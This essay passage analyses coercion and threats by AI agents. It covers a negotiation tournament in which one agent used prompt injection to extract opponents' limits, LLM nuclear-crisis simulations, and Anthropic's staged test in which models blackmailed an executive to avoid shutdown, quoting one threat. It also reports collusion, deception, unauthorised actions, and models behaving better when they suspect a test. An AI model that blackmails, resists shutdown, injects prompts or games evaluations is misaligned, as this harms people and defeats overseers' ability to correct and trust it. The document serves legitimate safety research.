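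A model could also behave better than it otherwise would if it suspects that somebody is looking for misconduct. Opus 4.8 worried that a competitor might report it for collusion, and in another case it declined to collude because this was "probably against the rules". When it refused to do something unethical, it seemed to be avoiding punishment, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explained its refusals by appealing to ethics and integrity. A model that refuses out of fear of punishment may not refuse when it thinks it won't be caught.

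Andon Labs raised a similar worry about Fable 5, which lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers tried to induce it. The company speculated that the model's limits depended on how easily others could detect the misconduct rather than how much harm it did. That is plausible, but a model might also refuse fraud because its training covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing.

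### A tournament of negotiating agents

A much larger experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), tested how an agent's style affects the deals it gets. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and every agent faced every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The agents haggled over the price of a chair and negotiated a lease and a job offer. The lease and the job offer each involved several issues and let both sides gain by trading concessions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions.

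The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance on a scale from 0 to 100. A warm agent is friendly and tries to understand the other side, and it can also be dominant, meaning assertive and focused on its own interests.

Warm agents reached agreement more often. Across all the lease and job negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, they also earned more points for themselves and created more value for the two sides combined. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant agents got more, although dominant agents' deals produced less total value.

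Both results can be true if, for example, a warm agent gains 45 from each deal and reaches a deal in 80 per cent of its negotiations, while a colder agent gains 55 but reaches a deal in only 60 per cent. The warm agent then gains an average of 36 per negotiation and the colder one 33. A company that looked only at its signed contracts would think the colder agent was the better negotiator.

Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. The dominant agents also had no means of coercion, because the most they could do to the other side was walk away. The tournament therefore supports part of the separability argument, by showing that instructions alone could make an agent easier to deal with or more demanding when the model was held constant. It doesn't show what a dominant agent would have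 done if it had a way to hurt its opponents.

The agent that claimed the most value used a different kind of attack. It was instructed to use prompt injection, which means putting text into a message so that another AI system treats it as a command. This made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then made an offer that was worse for the agent than the limit it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" The opponent could no longer protect itself by keeping its limit private, much like the scholar once the owner of the rare book learns how much he can pay.

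The tactic lost the agent the overall prize, because the organisers also scored each agent on the impression it left on the other side, and this one ranked in the bottom 4 per cent. (The agents rated each other, but their ratings correlated moderately with those of people who negotiated with AI agents.) The overall winner prepared carefully before each negotiation by working out its goals, its limits and what the other side might want, and it guarded this information when opponents tried to extract it. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for the impression it left.

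## Brinkmanship in theory and in simulated nuclear crises

A company can usually afford to start the price war it threatens, but a government that started a nuclear war would destroy itself along with its opponent, so the opponent may well think the threat is a bluff. Brinkmanship addresses this problem by raising the risk of a disaster that neither side wants or fully controls. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put AI models in charge of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models reasoned fluently about threats and often used nuclear weapons, but their threats usually failed, and no model ever chose to make a concession.

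### The threat that leaves something to chance

Suppose two countries want an island that is worth 10 to each. One country, the target, holds it. The other demands it and threatens to start a nuclear war in which each side would lose 1,000. Like the supplier's threat to dump its goods, this threat isn't credible, because once the target has refused, the threatener would rather get nothing than lose 1,000. A more destructive weapon would make the threat even less credible.

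The threatener could commit itself, for instance by building a machine that launches its missiles automatically after a refusal. But then one misunderstanding would ruin both countries. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described a less drastic option, "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener does something that might lead to war, without having to choose war. In one of his examples, two people share a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row.

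In brinkmanship, the outcome has to be partly beyond the threatener's control. A government that says it may or may not retaliate has only admitted that it hasn't decided, and the target will guess that it will choose peace when the time comes. But if the government sends troops into disputed territory, a false alarm or a panicking officer could start a war that neither side chose. Schelling compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper as one goes down, rather than the edge of a cliff. Someone on the slope may slip despite trying not to, and will drag down anyone roped to them.

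On this view, an army can deter an attack even if it would lose. Western forces in Europe might not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but fighting them would have raised the risk of a general war, which the Soviet Union also wanted to avoid.

### How much risk to run

Let r be the risk of war if the target resists. The target keeps the island unless war breaks out, so on average resisting gives it:

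10(1 − r) − 1,000r

Yielding gives it 0. It should therefore yield once r is above 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent.

The threatener runs the same risk. If it creates a 1 per cent risk, it gains 10 if the target yields and loses 10 on average (1 per cent of 1,000) if the target resists. The threat is therefore worth making only if the target yields more than half the time. Targets that should yield by this calculation may still resist, because the threatener may have misjudged how much they want the island or failed to make the danger clear to them.

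| Risk of war if the target resists | Threatener's average loss if the target resists | How often the target must yield for the threat to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | More than 50% |
| 2% | 20 | More than 67% |
| 5% | 50 | More than 83% |
| 100% | 1,000 | More than 99% |

The bottom row describes the automatic machine. Schelling concluded that a threatener should run the smallest risk that will make the target yield. A larger risk is better only if it makes many more targets yield. If 60 per cent would yield at a 1 per cent risk, the threatener gains 2 on average. Doubling the risk raises that average only if more than 73 per cent yield.

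The danger may also start before the target can give in. Schelling imagined a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw his gun out of the window. The car may crash before the hitchhiker understands what the driver wants. If a tenth of the risk has already been taken by the time the target yields, success is worth about 9 instead of 10, and the target must yield about 53 per cent of the time for the threat to be worthwhile.

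If the target holds out, both sides face the same choice again. Suppose the crisis carries a 1 per cent risk each day. Each new day looks much like the first, because the earlier risks have passed and the island is still in dispute. But two countries that are prepared from the start to hold out for ten days accept a total risk of almost 10 per cent, and an average loss of about 96 each, over an island worth 10.

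### What a small risk can extract

Schelling's calculation concerns a single demand. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, model an aggressor that can keep demanding payments from a victim indefinitely, where neither side can make binding promises. An aggressor that war would hurt gets nothing if its only choices are war and peace. If it can also take a visible step that leads to war with a small probability, it may be able to extract payments worth almost as much as the victim would lose in a war.

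Suppose the victim has been paying the aggressor 90 a year and stops. The risky step has a 1 per cent chance of causing a war, which would cost each side 100 a year from then on. If the aggressor does nothing, the victim concludes that it can refuse safely and never pays again. If the aggressor takes the step and payments resume, it can expect 99 per cent of 90 minus 1 per cent of 100, or 88.1 a year. The threat is credible because the aggressor has this income to protect, so it will take the step and repeat it for as long as the victim refuses. The victim would rather pay 90 a year than face a war sooner or later.

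The same model has an outcome in which the victim pays nothing because neither side expects the aggressor to act. In other outcomes, the aggressor takes the risky step every few years to keep its reputation. The result therefore shows how much brinkmanship could increase an aggressor's bargaining power, but not how much a particular aggressor will get.

An aggressor can also divide the harm into small pieces, as Schelling's landlords do when they turn off the water. Schwarz and Sonin give the example of the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade England. Publishing them would have made d'Eon a traitor in both countries' eyes, and the king at first refused d'Eon's demands. D'Eon then published a pamphlet of small extracts and hints. France let him stay in London and gave him an allowance.

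Paying in instalments can also help with the assurance problem, because an aggressor that expects yearly payments stands to lose them by attacking. Instalments may still fail if they make the aggressor stronger and both sides are risk-averse.

### How Payne's crises worked

Payne, of King's College London, simulated nuclear crises using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the players led two fictional states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army.

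Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it would do and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides acted at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 ranged from diplomatic protests to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne gave them. Nuclear signalling scored 125, the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon 450, and full nuclear war 1,000. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

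In the game, any action at the nuclear level also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally going one to three steps further up the list. Only the side that took the action knew the escalation was unintended.

### What the models did

The results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. The table leaves out the games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
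|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned that they could advance safely. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, so Claude thought its resolve was weakening and expected nothing worse than a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 instead targeted major cities, demanded surrender and won.

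Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when its actions scored below 200. It went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time between 200 and 500, which includes nuclear tests and the first tactical strikes, and 60 per cent of the time above 500. In King's College London's *shall we play a game*, Payne writes that the models build reputations in order to exploit them, and calls Claude the master of this. He may be right, but part of the pattern comes from sorting the turns by what Claude did. Even if Claude's signals had only been imprecise, its most extreme actions would have exceeded what it announced more often than they fell short of it.

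GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident turned a lesser action into a full attack. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a campaign of several tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets". Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game whose scenario described the enemy as about to strike first. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals count such accidents as the models' behaviour. Payne explains the accidents, but his table of nuclear use still shows GPT-5.2 reaching full nuclear war in 14 per cent of its games.

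At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which include threats and tests as well as attacks. The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, and the two succeeded at about the same rate.

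When the models de-escalated, they only did something less aggressive than before. None ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The most accommodating action any of them took was returning to the starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of their decisions.

### Why the threats rarely worked

In the island example, a threat that succeeded a quarter of the time at a 1 per cent risk would leave the threatener 5 worse off on average. In Payne's game, escalating could benefit a side even if its opponent stood firm, because the more aggressive side gained territory anyway. Much of what the models did was therefore closer to brute force than to coercion.

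The accidents didn't work as brinkmanship either. Brinkmanship requires both sides to recognise that events might get out of control. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions invited models to consider doing so. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression, so each accident made the side that had it look more hostile, without showing that backing down would make both sides safer.

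It is also unclear how well the public signals could have worked as threats. One part of Payne's appendix describes them as a way to communicate within a turn, but according to another, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn. If the second description is correct, a model saw the announcement of an attack only after the attack had happened. Even so, a signal could build a reputation, and a conditional threat could refer to later turns.

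Payne suggests that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet the game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But when GPT-5.2 played itself, each side also found the other highly credible, and the game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. What each side is committed to doing seems to matter more than how credible it is, though one game per model is not enough to establish this.

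### Reasoning about threats and reaching settlements

These games offer some evidence that being good at reasoning about threats doesn't make a model good at reaching settlements. The models predicted each other fairly well, tracked reputations and discussed commitment much as Schelling did, but none of this led to a negotiated concession. Claude often did more than it announced, which may have won it territory but also gave opponents little reason to believe that complying would make them safe.

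The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the simulation left almost no room for a settlement. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, and the menu of actions included no joint agreement in which each side gave up something. A model that wanted to withdraw had to do so alone and hope the other would follow. A bargaining range still existed in principle, since both sides could gain by avoiding a destructive war. But the rules treated mutual destruction as a separate ending only if both sides launched full attacks on the same turn. Payne's scoring had no clear equivalent to the disaster in the island example, which harms both sides far more than the prize would benefit them.

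In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 had 57 per cent of the two sides' combined nuclear power and still lost to every other model. It recognised that Claude was "interpreting restraint as weakness", but held back anyway. It wasn't willing to use coercion until a deadline made defeat look certain. Payne guesses that training on human feedback gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which extreme pressure could overcome, but he can't confirm this without access to the training.

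### Whether the game caused the escalation

The instructions made backing down look terrible. In one scenario, allies would desert a leader who seemed weak; in another, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction"; and in a third, losing would end the regime. But the models didn't simply obey. Claude opened the first-strike scenario against Gemini by returning to its starting positions, because it doubted the intelligence about an imminent attack, and it went on to win.

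League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report a small test of how goals affect escalation. Their AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even in a second version that gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in having no menu of moves, so they can't say which difference prevented escalation in the first two versions. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, changing only the goals and the type of moves.

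If their result holds up, it supports the view that an agent's objective matters more than its skill. The escalation could still be harmful, since governments and companies do give their negotiators objectives. But as with the vending-machine tests, games that reward only winning would be less informative about agents with other goals.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the models' behavior comes from the texts they learn from. Classic works on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't easily account for why GPT-5.2 was so passive in one set of games and so aggressive in another.

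It is also hard to isolate the effect of the deadlines, because Payne built them into particular scenarios with their own stories and stakes. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline, which suggests that time pressure did matter. But those rounds aren't among the games he lists for the tournament. If deadlines had no effect, the chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in games with deadlines is about 3 per cent. That is suggestive, but it is easy to find a pattern like this by searching the results afterwards for the most striking one.

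### Other models and human players

The models in Payne's study are now old. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and the market contests have used several later generations. But Payne sees a resemblance to an earlier study of his, in which older models from the same three companies played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games. Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's cooperated even when others exploited it, and Claude was flexible. Some of these differences may therefore persist across generations.

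*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest newer study but not a replication, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 written scenarios. About half were crises in which a nuclear power had to decide how far to escalate. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

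GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a change of model can't fully explain the contrast. A player that used nuclear weapons on 2 per cent of its turns would do so at least once in about a quarter of 15-turn games, but GPT-5.2 did so in all eight of its games with deadlines. Jensen and colleagues' questions had no opponent, score or later turns, and any of these could explain the difference. When the researchers added sentences that put the country's survival at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons only about 4 percentage points more often.

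The benchmark also shows that a fixed set of choices can hide answers models would otherwise give. The researchers repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice. In the arms control questions, where the original choices were to cooperate or not, models picked the new option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. Models that never make one-sided concessions might still propose a deal if the rules let them.

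Repeating a question often changed a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. Payne's 21 games might therefore have gone quite differently if he had run them again.

Earlier experiments also found escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't prevent it. However, results vary a lot by model and country. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*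 (2025) mentions a test in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States, but in Jensen and colleagues' study, models chose nuclear options least often for the United States (10 per cent) and most often for North Korea (31 per cent).

Few studies compare the models with people. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Payne's models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios, but Payne's study had no human players. Jensen and colleagues had none either, though they cite a wargame by Lamparth and colleagues about a crisis between the United States and China, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That game used older models and had no nuclear options. Even a direct comparison would have limits, because people playing wargames are more inclined to act than they would be in reality, as League and Dawson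 point out.

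## Blackmail tests and training models not to threaten

In the vending-machine contests and the nuclear crises, AI agents threatened one another. The most direct evidence about threats against people comes from staged blackmail tests, in which a model discovers a secret about someone who is about to shut it down. In 2025, most leading models tried blackmail in one such test. Anthropic has since trained its models to refuse almost every time, but it's less certain how they behave in situations unlike the tests.

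### The 2025 study

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each played Alex, an AI agent that read all the email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that its new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, would wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and replace it with a system with different goals. Other emails showed that Johnson was having an affair.

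Anthropic's researchers ruled out the obvious alternatives to blackmail. Colleagues had already tried to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive was unreachable on a flight, and Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone. In one run, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to Johnson's wife and superiors, then added a promise: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

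The table shows how often some of the models attempted blackmail, as a percentage of 100 runs. In the version with replacement only, Alex had no assigned goal, and the emails said the new system had the same priorities.

| Model | Conflicting goals and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | about 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
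| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | about 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 |

In a control version with neither a conflict nor a replacement, no model blackmailed Johnson. The models therefore needed a reason to blackmail him as well as a secret to use. GPT-4.1's reason seems to have been its assigned goal. Opus 4 blackmailed almost as often without an assigned goal, and Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a drive to survive, bad reasoning about what was good for the company, or suspicion of the set-up.

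A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. That is a large drop, but a company could hardly rely on a model that still ignored such a rule more than a third of the time.

### Why the test shows willingness more than skill

The test gave Alex leverage that a negotiator would usually have to find. The secret was in Alex's inbox, close to the news of its own shutdown, and Alex could use it by sending one email. Anthropic had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. It acknowledged that putting so many important facts side by side may have led models to treat the affair as a detail they were supposed to use.

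Anthropic counted attempts, so the rates don't show whether the blackmail would have worked. Johnson had good reasons to refuse. He could have wiped Alex as soon as he read the message, which would have prevented the disclosure unless Alex had arranged it beforehand. Giving in wouldn't have made him safe, because Alex would still have known about the affair and could have used it again. A skilled blackmailer would have had to solve both problems, which Schelling called credibility and assurance.

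Some models harmed Johnson without making any demand. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once posed as an automated security system and wrote to his wife, hoping a crisis at home would distract him from the wipe. Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company. In Schelling's terms, this is closer to brute force than to coercion, because Johnson could not avoid the harm by complying. A model that had learned only not to blackmail might still harm someone in this way.

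A high rate of blackmail is good evidence that a model was willing to coerce someone in that scene, but a low rate is harder to interpret, partly because the model may have suspected a test. In a further experiment, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. Opus 4 called it real in 107 of 500 runs and blackmailed in 55 per cent of those. It called it a test in 324 runs and blackmailed in 6.5 per cent of those. Its stated belief may not have driven its behaviour, but the gap suggests that obvious tests could make models look safer than they are.

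When it published the study, Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test. A member of its alignment-science team later said, in a remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that the point of the exercise was to have something "visceral" to describe to policymakers. This is a reason not to treat the rates as forecasts, though it doesn't undermine the results.

### What training changed

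*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail mainly to a gap in Anthropic's training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When given control of an email account, the model seems to have treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

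The researchers compared four kinds of extra training for Sonnet 4 using three staged tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without extra training, it misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
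| Similar scenes, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More scenes of that second kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final round of rewriting | Not given | 19% |

The result in the first row is surprising. Every example showed an AI turning down an opportunity much like those in the tests, yet misconduct fell by less than a third. It fell much more when the AI in the examples also explained its values.

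In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, for instance to someone who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm. This data worked as well as the largest set of scenes, though it used about a twenty-eighth as much text and was much less like the tests. It barely helped without the final rewriting, in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

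Whether the improvement extends beyond the staged tests matters more for coercion. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on scenes like the tests did not reduce misconduct. Anthropic had used such scenes to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later Claude models did.

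Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through further training by trial and error. Anthropic has similarly reported that models taught the content of their written rules generalise better from later alignment training.

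Telling the model to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals made misconduct more common on its own. But when the researchers put that instruction in front of well-behaved answers during training, misconduct afterwards fell by more than it did without the instruction. A company may well give its negotiating agent an instruction like this, as Andon Labs did in its vending-machine tests, so a model that refuses to make threats only under polite instructions would give the other side little protection.

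### Whether the refusals hold elsewhere

Anthropic applied these methods to every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 scored 0 per cent on the blackmail and related tests. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour in situations they didn't test. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is more pessimistic, and wrote in an *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly.

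The two positions are compatible, because in *Teaching Claude Why* some training carried over and some didn't. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also supports the hopeful side. In that study, AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods still worked on a test the agents hadn't trained against, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already exist for those problems, and a veiled threat in a negotiation is harder to recognise and so harder to train against.

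A model may also refuse because it has noticed the test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda recalls that Sonnet 4.5 seemed to show no misalignment until it became clear that the model could tell when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, its rate of misconduct rose from 0 to 8 per cent. Training a model on thousands of staged scenes might teach it to recognise them, which would explain why Sonnet 4.5 did well on the tests and worse elsewhere.

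A model's writing doesn't always reveal such suspicions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated a model's internal activity into text and found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test but didn't mention it (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

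Recent incidents involved harm to outsiders, though not blackmail. In 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and an earlier set of incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. That description also fits Alex, and a negotiating agent that would damage a shop to win a better price.

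The company became less confident as a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026) that the risk is still low for the next version. These ratings concern only catastrophes, so a model that often threatens suppliers could still deserve a low one.

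### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should influence people by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting their weaknesses. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. These rules are mostly about methods, so they are closest to the view that defines coercion by what the coercer does.

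The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on limits to the model's goals and authority. The model should not pursue its own survival or try to avoid shutdown as an end in itself, and it should not break the law. An agent that followed the first rule would have had no motive of its own to blackmail Johnson. The second rule applies when a user wants the model to make the threat. It comes closer to a baseline of rights, because the law determines which threats are wrongful.

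Neither document sets out a theory of coercion, which would matter mainly for lawful threats. Pakistan International Airlines acted within its rights when it cut Times Travel's tickets, so a rule against breaking the law wouldn't have stopped an AI agent from doing the same. A rule about being considerate might have, but it's vague enough that two careful readers could disagree about what it requires. A rule about honesty would forbid an invented quote, but a supplier that really will dump its goods can threaten to do so without lying.

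A model trained on the advice data draws on both views in its reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues print a sample in which the model objects to the method, citing "manipulating someone through threats" and the violation of Johnson's privacy. It also reasons that the company's leaders have a right to change direction, so Johnson would be giving up a decision that was his to make. It even rejects reporting the affair to his superiors, because the affair has no legitimate connection to the decision about the wipe. This resembles the rule against linking a permissible act to an unrelated demand, which some philosophers add to explain blackmail.

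### Testing for bargaining without threats

Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct but not bargaining, so their results don't show whether a model can learn not to make threats and still negotiate well. The vending-machine results don't show this either, because Opus 4.8's lower earnings had several possible causes.

A better test would have the same model bargain for the supplier before and after training. In the first round, the supplier cannot harm the shop, and an equal split of the gain gives the supplier 40. If the trained model still gets about 40 and finds improvements such as a better delivery plan, it has kept its bargaining ability. If it settles for 30, the training has made it too willing to concede.

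In the second round, the supplier can spend 5 to cut the shop's fallback from 30 to 0. A model that uses this threat can get 52.5, while one that refuses should still get about 40. The difference of 12.5 comes from refusing to make the threat, so scoring the two models only by the supplier's share would wrongly suggest that the training had damaged the second one's bargaining. Testers could add a further round in which they explicitly tell the model to make the threat, since its owner might do so.

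The scoring would have to allow honest warnings. A supplier's agent that isn't allowed to mention its other buyer can't use its outside option, and would do badly for reasons unrelated to coercion. The scoring should also count harm without a demand, like the email to Johnson's wife, and attempts to get another agent to make the threat. The leverage should be scattered through ordinary business records, and the shop should be able to answer, refuse and make threats too.

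Showing that a model reliably avoids threats takes many test runs. A model that makes threats in 3 per cent of negotiations has about a one in twenty chance of making none in 100 runs. If it then handled 10,000 negotiations a year, it would make about 300 threats. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a threat, and even those would be weak evidence if the model knew they were tests. Researchers could repeat some of the runs while suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether it then makes threats.

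## Making threats harmless or unprofitable

Training a company's AI agent to be less willing to threaten people doesn't stop rivals' agents from making threats, but the company can also change how its own agent responds to them. Skill at coercion is of little use against a target that won't give in, or one that loses nothing when the coercer carries out the threat.

### Never giving in

Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking a small company unless the company leaves the local market. The adverts would cost the company $500. Leaving would cost it $300 and bring the rival $300.

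| | Company gives in to threats | Company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Rival commits itself to the threat | Rival +300, company −300 | Rival −100, company −500 |
| Rival makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the company gives in with probability q, the rival gains 300q − 100(1 − q) on average, so the threat is profitable only if q is above 25 per cent. A rival that knows the company will always refuse has no reason to threaten it. Always refusing then costs the company nothing, and it works even if the company cannot hurt the rival.

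Announcing a policy of refusing threats fails if the rival has already committed itself. Suppose the rival has signed an order with an agency that will charge $100 and run the adverts unless the company leaves by Friday. The company must choose between losing $300 by leaving and $500 by staying, and announcing a policy can't undo the order. Refusing makes sense only if a reputation for refusing is worth more than the extra $200.

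The order of moves therefore matters a lot. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems notes that a commitment can make a one-off threat credible. If both sides can commit, the first to do so has the advantage, as long as the other sees the commitment before making its own. If neither sees the other's commitment in time, they end up with −100 and −500, the worst result for both.

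A refusal policy may also provoke the people it is meant to deter. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, reasons that such a policy lowers what threateners can gain, so they might punish targets for adopting it by harming things the targets really care about. Baumann doesn't consider this decisive, and refusal may still be worth the risk. The agent must also be able to recognise a threat. A shop's agent that rejected everything resembling a threat might break off talks with a supplier that had only given an honest warning about its other buyer.

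### Races to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how agents may behave if they care only about the consequences of their choices and not about how a situation arose. Such agents are bullies, who threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and also cowards, who give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. Because an agent that knows about a credible threat will adapt to it, each wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment.

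Agents in a hurry make commitments before they have thought them through. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies severely. Neither intends to exploit anyone, but they use different formulas for a fair deal, so when they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they go to war.

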